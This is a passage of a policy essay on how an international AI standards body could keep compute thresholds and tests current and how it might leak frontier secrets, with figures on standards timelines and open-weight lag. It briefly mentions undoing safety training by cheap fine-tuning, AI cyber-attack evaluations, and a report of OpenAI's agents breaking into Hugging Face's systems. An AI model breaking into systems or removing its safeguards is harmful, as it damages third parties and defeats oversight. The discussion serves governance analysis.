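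Ho, Denain and colleagues do much the same with real data: 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models have taken all the same tests, so they first put models and tests on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. On their scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and α = 4 they would get about 17% and 93%. The fit uses only scores, and the researchers then add training computation and release dates to estimate progress in algorithms.

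This method works best for general capability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than the single scale predicted, and several Claude models did worse on an image-based test. A body that wanted a threshold for a specific skill, such as hacking, would need scores on tests of that skill, because efficiency in that area may grow faster or slower than average.

### Where the estimate fails

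A regulator's estimate is only as recent as the newest model the regulator knows about. Suppose that C's developer discovers a method five times better still and hasn't yet used it in a reported model. It could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, half the updated threshold, and expect a score of about 64, well above the danger level. Trager and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the secret gain is tenfold. The regulator could ask the developer how much less computation its best method now needs, and the developer could answer with a number without revealing the method. The developer may well have that number, since companies usually run smaller experiments before a large training run. But to check the answer, someone would have to look at the experiments, which could reveal the method.

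Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported computation, because the developer may have under-reported. This check is sensible, but it would also flag an honest developer with a better method. Regulators could often use hardware records to determine whether the developer used more computation than it reported, but if it didn't, they would need other evidence to learn why the model did so well.

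Computation used when a model runs can also distort the estimate. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before they answer. Erben and colleagues think that techniques like this have weakened the link between training computation and capability. Suppose C scored 57 only because it had a hundred times as long as A for each question, and would have scored 50 in the same time. Then its training was no more efficient than A's. The regulator can correct the estimate by testing both models under the same limits, which requires no secret knowledge. The threshold is harder to fix, because a user with enough chips could still get the dangerous performance from a model whose training computation looked modest.

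The estimate can also go wrong when one model is trained on another's outputs. If the developer of C trained it on B's answers, part of C's skill would come from B's 10²⁶ FLOP, which C's own total doesn't include. C would look five times as efficient, but a developer without access to B couldn't repeat the result with so little compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues leave such models, known as distilled models, out of their estimate. A regulator could do the same only if it knew which models were distilled. Hardware records may not show this, because B may have run on another company's chips, and C's developer may have reasons to hide it if it used a competitor's model without permission.

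Finally, benchmarks stop being useful, often within months or a few years. OpenAI's o3 has an estimated capability of 2.51, a little below GPT-5. On the imaginary benchmark of difficulty 2, the two would get about 88% and 93%. On an easier one, with D = 1, they would get 99.8% and 99.9%, and a few faulty questions would hide the difference. Benchmarks can also be too hard to rate reliably. Ho, Denain and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models do well on them yet. A regulator therefore needs a steady supply of new tests. Writing them takes expertise, mostly in the subject of the test.

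### What is left of the first premise

If the threshold is meant to follow the largest models, there is no conflict between keeping it current and containing dangerous knowledge. To hold the level of danger fixed instead, the body needs to know how efficient the best methods are, which it can usually estimate from how much computation models used and how they scored. It also needs truthful answers to a few questions, such as whether a model learned from another model's outputs. Only measuring the unreported gain seems to require someone outside the company to see frontier methods, and that person could work for a national regulator and pass on a single number.

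Even full knowledge of a method might not give the IAIO that number, because reading a new training recipe doesn't reveal how much computation it saves on a large model. To find out, researchers have to train models with and without the change, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive at the scale of frontier models. They suggest that regulators might fund a few targeted experiments. A standards body that couldn't afford them would still have to rely on the developer's own measurements, even if it had the recipe.

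The EU's experience so far also suggests that a lack of secret information is not the main obstacle to updating a threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and in July the law still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

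## How fast AI standards go out of date and how fast they are revised

The European Commission can update its compute threshold with a single legal act, but has let it go out of date. Most standards are harder to change because they are long and dozens of countries must agree on the wording. Trager and colleagues' second premise, that a standards body will need frontier knowledge again and again, depends on standards going out of date quickly and on someone revising them quickly. Some parts of a standard go out of date quickly, but quick revision has been rare so far.

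### How a standard ages

A number in a standard can drift away from what it stood for, as a compute threshold does when training methods improve.

A test can also stop being useful for comparing models once their scores approach the maximum. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a certain level, which may be all that a capability threshold requires, but it can't show how far the model has passed that level. In June 2026 Epoch also addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so a standard that had adopted the original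 set would have needed revision even if models had not improved.

Finally, a standard's scope can miss a new kind of risk. In January 2026, ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and computing, announced EN 304 223, a standard on the security of AI systems (ETSI, 2026). It mostly covers attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. OpenAI's September proposals for containing models during training deal partly with the risk that an AI system attacks somebody else. The ETSI standard includes a phase for secure development, but ETSI wrote the standard for systems intended for real-world use, so it may not cover a model that a company builds only for its own experiments.

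A committee can replace a number in a standard in one meeting if its members agree on the new one. A new test takes longer, since someone has to write the questions and try them on several models. Widening a standard's scope usually means starting a new project, and committees tend to stall at that step. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reported that European work on AI standards was running late partly because members struggled to agree which new projects to start and what they should cover.

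### The ISO and IEC procedure

An ISO/IEC standard begins as a proposal that the committee's national members vote on. A working group then writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and all of ISO's full members can vote on the result. According to ISO, the text passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If it fails, the committee has to revise it. The last vote is a yes-or-no vote on the final draft.

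ISO's list of project stages allows 12 weeks for the first of these two ballots and 8 for the second, which makes 20 weeks of voting even if the text doesn't change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, says that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would more than double during the ballots alone.

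ISO and IEC have tried to stop projects from taking too long. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that a single rulebook for both organisations would take effect on 5 October. Slides by Japan's standards bodies, JISC/JSA (2026), set out the new time limits. ISO and IEC will automatically cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage (the first of the two ballots) after 30 months, or the approval stage after 36. A committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months, but only for a full International Standard. Before any of this, a preliminary project can spend 24 months on the programme without becoming a formal proposal.

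ISO has long reviewed its published standards at least every five years, and its Technical Specifications, which are provisional documents, at least every three. The new rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), has a section on "stability dates", which IEC has used to tell readers how long a document will stay unchanged. These dates are more useful to plug manufacturers than to people who test chatbots.

### Testing generative AI

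ISO/IEC 42119-8 is a planned Technical Specification for testing generative AI, which produces text or images. Singapore proposed it, building on a toolkit its government had already developed. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind, covering benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

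The vote on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. The project started on 12 September 2025, according to the entry from the German institute DIN, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. The committee considered it in April 2026 at a meeting in Singapore attended by more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a newly registered project, with a draft prepared by a working group. If the 36 months run from September 2025, the committee has until about September 2028 to reach the approval stage.

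The document may already be out of date when it appears. Its full title limits it to "prompt-based text-to-text systems", which answer typed requests in writing. An agent that operates a computer for hours doesn't fit that description well. The general advice, such as how to interpret and document test results, will probably last longer. A related document on testing AI, ISO/IEC (2025), came out in November 2025 and mostly adapts an existing series of software-testing standards.

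Even terminology standards such as ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, need updating. The 12-page amendment that will add generative AI to it was still a draft three years later. A Slovenian catalogue entry for the European edition, ISO/IEC (2025), shows that the enquiry closed in November 2025 and lists publication for March 2027. By then the original standard will be more than four years old.

### The European delays

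In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess credit. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The request covers ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity, and the drafters could not always reuse an existing text. The Commission explains that ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, has different aims from the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so Europe needed a new standard.

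That new standard, EN 18286, was the first to be completed. The Commission listed it in the Official Journal in October 2026, 41 months after the request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives companies a presumption of conformity only with the Act's article on quality management. The other harmonised standards were still in preparation.

The EU eventually changed the law to allow for the delay. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and the amending law gives the late standards as one reason. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the committee is late again, companies will have to comply without the standards.

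By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It relies instead on a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months after the AI Act's deadline. A company that signs the code doesn't get the presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can give.

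Most of these figures are for first editions. A revision may go faster because the members have already argued about the basic terms. But nobody has yet had to revise one of these AI standards while companies and regulators were relying on it, and those companies would have a reason to resist changes.

### Quicker examples

ETSI took about nine months to turn a provisional text on AI security into a European Standard. It issued the text in April 2025 as a 15-page Technical Specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), and a draft of the full standard followed in September. According to the standard's Slovenian catalogue entry, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), the public enquiry ended on 30 November and the Slovenian edition is dated 6 January 2026. ETSI announced the standard on 14 January.

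Part of the explanation is that the members already had a text, and work on that text must have started before April 2025. The content is also general. Its 13 principles and their requirements cover a system's life from design to retirement, and most should still make sense when models become more capable. A standard that set a pass mark for hacking ability would have given the members more to disagree about and gone out of date faster.

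Civil aviation shows how a treaty body can revise binding rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) puts its technical standards in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944, and says a proposal takes about two years on average to be adopted. Under Article 90, ICAO's council can change an annex by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect within three months, or later if the council decides, unless a majority of member states object. Silence therefore counts as acceptance, although a government can notify ICAO that its own practice will differ.

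| Document | Starting point | End point or latest stage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, testing generative AI | Project begins, September 2025 | Working draft, June 2026 | 9 months, unfinished |
| ISO/IEC 22989, generative AI amendment | Original standard, 2022 | European edition listed for March 2027 | More than 4 years |
| EN 18286, quality management | Commission's request, May 2023 | Official Journal, October 2026 | 41 months |
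| ETSI EN 304 223, AI security | Provisional text, April 2025 | Full standard, January 2026 | 9 months |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Drafting begins, September 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | 9 months |
| ICAO annexes | Proposal | Adoption | About 2 years on average |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because some start with a request and others with a finished text. Still, every AI document took at least nine months. If the doubling time in Trout and colleagues' report holds, the length of tasks that agents can complete grows almost fivefold in nine months.

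### Ways to revise faster, and what they cost

The ICAO arrangement separates a stable main text from annexes that members can change more easily. ETSI plans something similar, a technical report that will apply its 13 principles to generative AI, with more specific requirements where necessary. An IAIO could put the duty to test for dangerous capabilities in its main text and the tests themselves in an annex. But the test results may determine which companies can release a model, so the annex would contain much of what governments care about. A technical committee might then be able to quickly change the effect of a main text that governments had negotiated for years.

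Another approach is to have fewer people write the draft. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC asked their AI committee to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups can still comment before the public enquiry. If the enquiry goes well, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves months, but the published standard may have known faults.

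According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved about working methods and who may take part. He sees a tension between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support.

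In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a related concern. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness in how the standards are developed. The fast track can't have caused that dispute, because the ombudsman's case file shows that the complainant had already met the Commission in January 2025 to discuss transparency and the range of experts on the committee. But the dispute suggests that the process had little legitimacy it could give up for speed.

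A body can also publish a provisional specification first and seek full agreement later, as ETSI did. Companies can start using the specification sooner, and the body learns from their experience. However, the full ETSI standard carries more weight than the earlier specification because national standards organisations reviewed and approved it, according to CADE (2026), a civil-society project on digital policy. A government may hesitate to restrict trade over a document that those organisations have not approved.

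NIST, the American standards agency, tries to save time at the start of the process. Under its "Zero Drafts" pilot, begun in 2025, it collects public comments, writes a preliminary text and offers it to standards bodies as a starting point. The later votes still take as long as before. Singapore's proposal for 42119-8 also built on a good deal of earlier work, but it was still a working draft a year after the vote on the proposal. A government that supplies the first text also gains influence over the final version, because other members have to argue for each change.

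Expiry dates put pressure on a standards body to act. The 36-month rule at ISO and IEC ends unfinished projects, and ISO has long limited Publicly Available Specifications, a kind of provisional document, to six years. An IAIO could go further and let every test in its annexes lapse after, say, 12 months unless the members renewed it. Outdated tests would then disappear without a vote to remove them. But members who disliked a test could end it just by delaying its renewal, and any national laws that referred to it would have a gap until the members agreed on a new one.

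### Standardise early or wait

One argument for setting standards early is that waiting doesn't always produce better evidence. Insurers normally start with limited cover and extend it as they collect data on losses. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI agents, because the data describe systems that companies have already replaced. They recommend detailed standards for agents, on the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) studies how rules in different countries could fit together and draws lessons from four other fields, including nanotechnology and the internet. One lesson is to agree early on definitions and methods of measurement. Even so, the paper's programme for governments runs for 60 months, and early standardisation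 takes up the first 18.

The case for waiting is that a bad standard can do more harm than none. Regulators may presume a company is safe because it passed a test that later turns out to be faulty, as many FrontierMath problems did. Companies that have paid to comply will want to keep the rule. Frequent revision also favours participants who can afford full-time staff, which is partly why Roberts and Ziosi want formal bodies to stick to well-established topics.

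How long to wait before setting a standard should depend on what it contains and how bad the danger is. Definitions, reporting formats and record-keeping rules are fairly safe to set early. ISO/IEC 22989 missed generative AI, but a 12-page amendment can add the new terms without replacing the old ones. Pass marks are riskier to set early, because a wrong one gives false assurance. Yet if a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, a rough test now is probably better than a good one in 2029, provided that regulators treat a pass as provisional and don't presume that the model is safe.

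### What speed means for secrecy

A slow standards body gets little benefit from secret knowledge. Suppose that its drafters stop taking in new information D months before a standard enters into force, and that it replaces the standard every R months. The knowledge behind the rule is D months old on the first day and D + R months old on the last, so its average age is

D + R/2

With D at 12 and R at 60, the knowledge a body works with is 42 months old on average. If the drafters used only published research that trailed the frontier by a year, the average would be 54 months, about 29% more. With D at 2 and R at 6, relying on the same research would raise the average from 5 months to 17, more than tripling it. These numbers are invented, and the real lag between discovery and publication varies by method, but they show why a fast body has much more reason than a slow one to ask for access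 to the companies' latest work.

A fast body would also need ten rounds of briefings over five years, compared with one for a slow body. That schedule probably requires permanent staff with permanent access. Whether Trager and colleagues' second premise holds therefore depends largely on how the body chooses to work. At their present pace, ISO and IEC could write most of their AI standards from public sources and lose little.

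An IAIO could avoid part of the problem by updating the parts that age quickly separately from the rest. Its main text could come from published science and change every few years, while a small group with access to recent results kept the numbers and tests current. This group would work faster than a full committee and expose the secrets to fewer people, but everyone outside it would have to accept its figures with less chance to check them. European experts objected to a small drafting group even though the group's standards for high-risk systems needed little or no frontier knowledge.

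## How a standards body could spread dangerous knowledge

A small drafting group with access to recent results would still hold secrets that someone could steal. The harm from a leak depends on what the group knows, who gets it, and how soon they would have learned it anyway. Trager and colleagues name several ways the secrets could leak, but say little about how much each would matter.

### What could leak

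Of everything the body could leak, model weights would help the most people. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains why nobody can undo a public release of weights. Users can remove the safeguards and copy the weights to private systems that nobody monitors. The same is true of stolen weights. But people who write standards rarely need a model's weights, so the body can mostly avoid this danger by never accepting any.

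Training methods only help someone who can train a large model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions with GPUs, the chips used for AI, in only 30 countries. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. A stolen training method would probably be useless at first to most governments and almost all criminal groups, but a few well-equipped rivals could use it immediately. More could use it if it let them train with a tenth of the usual chips.

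Evaluation details can help people with far fewer resources. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues mention two kinds that could do harm: ways to add capabilities to a model after its release, and specific ways to hurt people with AI systems. Someone with nothing more than a downloaded open-weight model could use both. The first kind may be getting more important because, according to Fast Company Middle East, much of the progress now comes after a model is released.

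*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a testing technique that also improves models. Telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Evaluators use such techniques to find out the most a model can do, and developers have built this one into the standing instructions of some models. Anyone trying to build a dangerous ability can also use a good test for that ability to measure their progress.

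Hands-on skill is the hardest kind of knowledge to leak, because documents contain little of it. An engineer who has run many large training jobs may notice early that one is going wrong without being able to explain how they can tell. Still, well-funded companies seem to acquire the skill quickly. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), estimated that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to roughly match the best open models. Some had started building such models only after the success of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. They may have hired people who already had the skill, or learned it from open models and papers.

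### Staff and stored data

Trager and colleagues suggest that IAIO staff could serve limited terms, with quotas to ensure that they come from many regions. That would make the organisation fairer, but people with secret knowledge would keep leaving. If 40 posts gave access to secrets and each term lasted four years, about 140 people would have held one within ten years. Many would go home to work for their government, a university or an AI company. Even if they stole nothing, they would remember which methods work, and that would be useful to their new employers. A foreign state could also use money or threats to recruit someone still in post.

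A former employee's knowledge becomes less useful as methods change, but an intruder who copies the organisation's files, on the premises or by cyber-attack, gets all the current material at once. Those files might also cover the methods of several leading AI companies, with notes on which work best, whereas an employee of one company mostly knows that company's methods. That could make a standards body a more attractive target than any single company.

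It might also be an easier target, because drafts and comments would also be stored on national delegations' computers. Trager and colleagues expect some countries' cybersecurity to be too weak to protect sensitive data. They give this as a reason for those countries to let the IAIO monitor firms on their behalf, but those countries' delegates would presumably still receive drafts.

Attacks on poorly defended computers are getting cheaper. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, at an estimated $46 a run compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded organisation, but a small ministry that receives drafts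 may be more like the simulated network.

### What the text and its revisions give away

People can also learn from the text of a standard. If a rule bans a particular way of training, readers learn that the method exists and probably works well enough to tempt developers. A rule that prescribes a result reveals less. Bucknall and colleagues favour rules about results, but their reason is that governments can agree on them more easily than on technical procedures.

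Even a number published without explanation can reveal something if it changes suddenly. Suppose a body that normally adjusts its compute threshold in small steps cuts it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP all at once. Readers could guess that some developer has found a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency. They wouldn't learn how, but a rival that knows the gain exists can assign more people to look for it.

When a standards body adds a test for some skill, readers might infer that an unreleased model has it. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that company insiders can use models, or hear about them, before they are announced. A standards body with good access would have some of the same advance knowledge, and its revisions to the rules could reveal it.

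Software developers face a similar problem when they publish a security fix. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Most revisions of a standard should give away much less than a software fix, because a fix shows an attacker which lines of code were faulty, while a new threshold is a single number. A revision could give away more if it names the training settings that cause the problem.

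### States that join in order to learn

Trager and colleagues warn that states could use monitoring to study rival companies. The same risk applies to drafting, which may offer easier opportunities. A delegation can learn about rivals by asking for the technical reasons behind a rule before it votes, sending its best engineers to the working group, or volunteering to lead a project. Honest delegations do these things too, so other members would have trouble spotting a dishonest one.

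The evidence that states exploit standards bodies is mostly about trade. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors have pushed favourable standards through the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over national ones, which helps China justify imposing those standards on foreign companies. But Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well. They give no example of a state that joined a standards body to extract secrets.

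A state gains most from frontier knowledge if it has plenty of chips but is behind in methods. Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. China might therefore learn more from membership than most countries. The standards body also needs China as a member more than any other country if its rules are to cover the strongest developers outside the United States.

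### How the knowledge would spread anyway

The fourth premise, that a leak does harm that would not have happened anyway, is weakest where methods spread quickly without a standards body.

Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, are a recent example. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 but kept most of its training method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model of the same kind, and a paper on how it was trained. According to Gomes, DeepSeek claimed to rival the leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost, despite severe American restrictions on chip exports. DeepSeek's method may differ from OpenAI's, but any developer could now read about one way to get a similar result.

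Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* by Okolo and Raji (2026) cites an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent migrates abroad. Theft also spreads knowledge, but it is hard to measure because a company may not notice it, or may notice and not disclose it.

Knowledge can also spread through distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies want the government to regulate Chinese developers' use of distillation. It transfers some of a model's skills without revealing how the original developer trained it. Distillation requires only query access, so a leak from a standards body would add little for someone who can already query the model.

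Finally, companies give away the weights of capable models. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

A standards body with a few dozen trusted staff looks minor next to these channels, but an international official may take a method to a rival state. Thousands of people at the leading companies could leak methods, and many of them know more than a drafter ever would. When a researcher moves between two Californian companies, however, the method goes to a competitor under the same laws. Even a few officials could matter if they spread a method that would otherwise have stayed within one country for years.

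### What the open-weight lag measures

The best available figures on diffusion compare the capabilities of open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the older model's.

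For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (149.7), released on 13 November 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five days later. Judged by scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

| Source and period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Open and closed models, general capability | 3 months |
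| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general capability | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

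The true gaps may be larger. Epoch's researchers point out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would really be seven or eight. But testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse, so this correction could be too large.

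A lag in capability doesn't measure how quickly a training method spreads. A developer may know the method and still fall behind because it has too few chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer can also catch up without learning the leader's method, by using distillation or a method of its own.

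Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2, just below the 150.0 scored by GPT-5, from the previous August. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative. Moonshot's methods may have been more efficient, but we can't tell from the scores whether they resembled OpenAI's. The scores are also consistent with distillation, or with training aimed at public benchmarks.

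The lag still matters if weights or evaluation details leak. If anybody could download an equally capable model six months later, the theft of a model gives most users roughly a six-month head start. That could be serious for hacking, where defenders need the time to repair their systems. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps of April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared.

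### Comparing diffusion with revision

Whether a standards body would have to hold secrets depends on how long a new method takes to reach other developers and how long the body takes to revise its standard, both counted from the day a company discovers the method. If the method reaches other developers before the new standard takes effect, the body can probably work from public knowledge. If it reaches them later, the body has to learn the secret or publish a standard that ignores it.

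Suppose a company's new method takes nine months to become public and the standards body takes 36 months to revise its standard. By the time the revision takes effect, the method has been public for 27 months, so the body never had to hold a secret. If the body instead takes only three months, the revision takes effect six months before the method becomes public, so the drafters must learn about the method from the company while it is still secret.

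The comparison makes the body look slightly better than it should, because its drafters need the knowledge before the standard takes effect. If a revision takes 12 months and the last six go to drafting and voting, they need the knowledge by month six, but it becomes public only in month nine. They could keep it secret for those three months, or wait until it is public and finish three months late. Waiting seems better for most standards.

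If d is the time to diffusion, r the revision time and D the time for drafting and voting, the body holds the secret for

d − (r − D)

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. For the fast body, with d at 9, r at 3 and D at 2, this comes to eight months. If companies made six such discoveries a year, the body would hold about four live secrets at any moment.

The answer also depends on whom the body wants to keep the method from. Nine months might be enough for the method to reach a competing company that hires from the same universities, while a criminal group may never learn to use it. The body should therefore base its answer on how long the actors it worries about would take to learn to use the method, which may be much longer than the open-weight lag. It also needs some idea of how important the method is, since a six-month head start with a minor improvement hardly matters.

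### What rival states could share

Bucknall and colleagues examine which areas of technical safety work rival governments could share, and consider four risks of sharing. Joint work might improve dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help a rival more than one's own country. It might also expose other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do damage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of work against these risks by reasoning from examples, without experiments or numerical scores.

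Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and the writing of shared protocols to be the easier areas. Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computation a training run used. A method for checking that number is unlikely to improve anyone's models, although inspectors in a data centre might learn about its chips and security. Protocols include standards, companies' safety frameworks and a common definition of an AI incident. Helping to write them need not reveal secrets, because they mostly record what all the parties already know. Bucknall and colleagues worry more that governments will use the process for political ends.

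Infrastructure and evaluations seem harder to share safely. A jointly owned computing cluster can run safety experiments, but a member could also use it to build something harmful. Joint evaluations may expose techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities, or details of a country's computer networks. Some of this work is fairly safe to share, such as general software for running tests, or tests for false and biased content.

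Robert Trager and two of his co-authors on the IAIO proposal also worked on this later paper. Its favourable verdict on standards does not necessarily contradict the concern about the IAIO, because the two papers mostly describe different standards. Bucknall and colleagues assume that the parties share the relevant knowledge before they start writing, whereas the difficult case for the IAIO is a standard that depends on something only one company or country knows. Bucknall and colleagues suggest avoiding topics that would require sensitive detail, which protects secrets but may leave out some of the standards that matter most.

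Standards for dangerous capabilities also span more than one of the four areas. Bucknall and colleagues count deciding when a model poses an unacceptable risk as work on protocols, but applying that decision requires measuring what the model can do, which is an evaluation. Two rivals might agree that no company should release a model that can take over a power grid, and still refuse to show each other how they would test for that ability.

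### The case against restriction

Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models may move the risk elsewhere without reducing it. People who lose access may turn to unapproved tools, rely more on foreign cloud services, or choose providers outside Western regulation. Something similar has already happened under export controls. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

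Keeping weights closed also doesn't stop people from removing safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. This worked on a closed model as well, because its developer let customers fine-tune it. Gomes wants safeguards built into chips and an international institution similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than the release of everything without controls.

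Defenders may lose something too. AISI acknowledges that some safety research, including some of its own, requires open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a criminal group can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot.

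These arguments are mostly about weights and don't justify giving a standards body every company's training methods. A hospital can defend itself with an open model without knowing how the developer trained it, and keeping training methods from a committee doesn't push anybody towards smuggled chips. But a country with no expertise in frontier training will struggle to judge whether a standard is sound.

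Okolo and Raji argue that most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania already have too little say in AI governance. European rules can spread to countries that had no part in writing them, where they may not fit local conditions. The African Union's 2024 strategy, for example, includes environmental risks such as electronic waste and data centres' water use. A drafting group limited to states that can protect frontier secrets might pay little attention to these risks.

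Writing a standard on water use doesn't require knowing anyone's training methods, so the body could open that work to all its members and restrict only the topics that do require such knowledge. But the states with the secrets would probably decide which topics were too sensitive to share, and the other members would have little way of checking those decisions.

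## Earlier bodies that had to hold dangerous knowledge

In 1946 the United States had most of the secrets of the atomic bomb and was trying to design an international body that would need to know them. American planners had to decide how much to tell that body, and when, knowing that a rival would learn the same things. Their plan never came into force, but they left a detailed record of their reasoning. Two later organisations, one for nuclear energy and one for chemical weapons, have faced parts of the same problem in practice.

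### Why an agency of inspectors would fall behind

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Their physicist, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The other three were business executives. After about seven weeks the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

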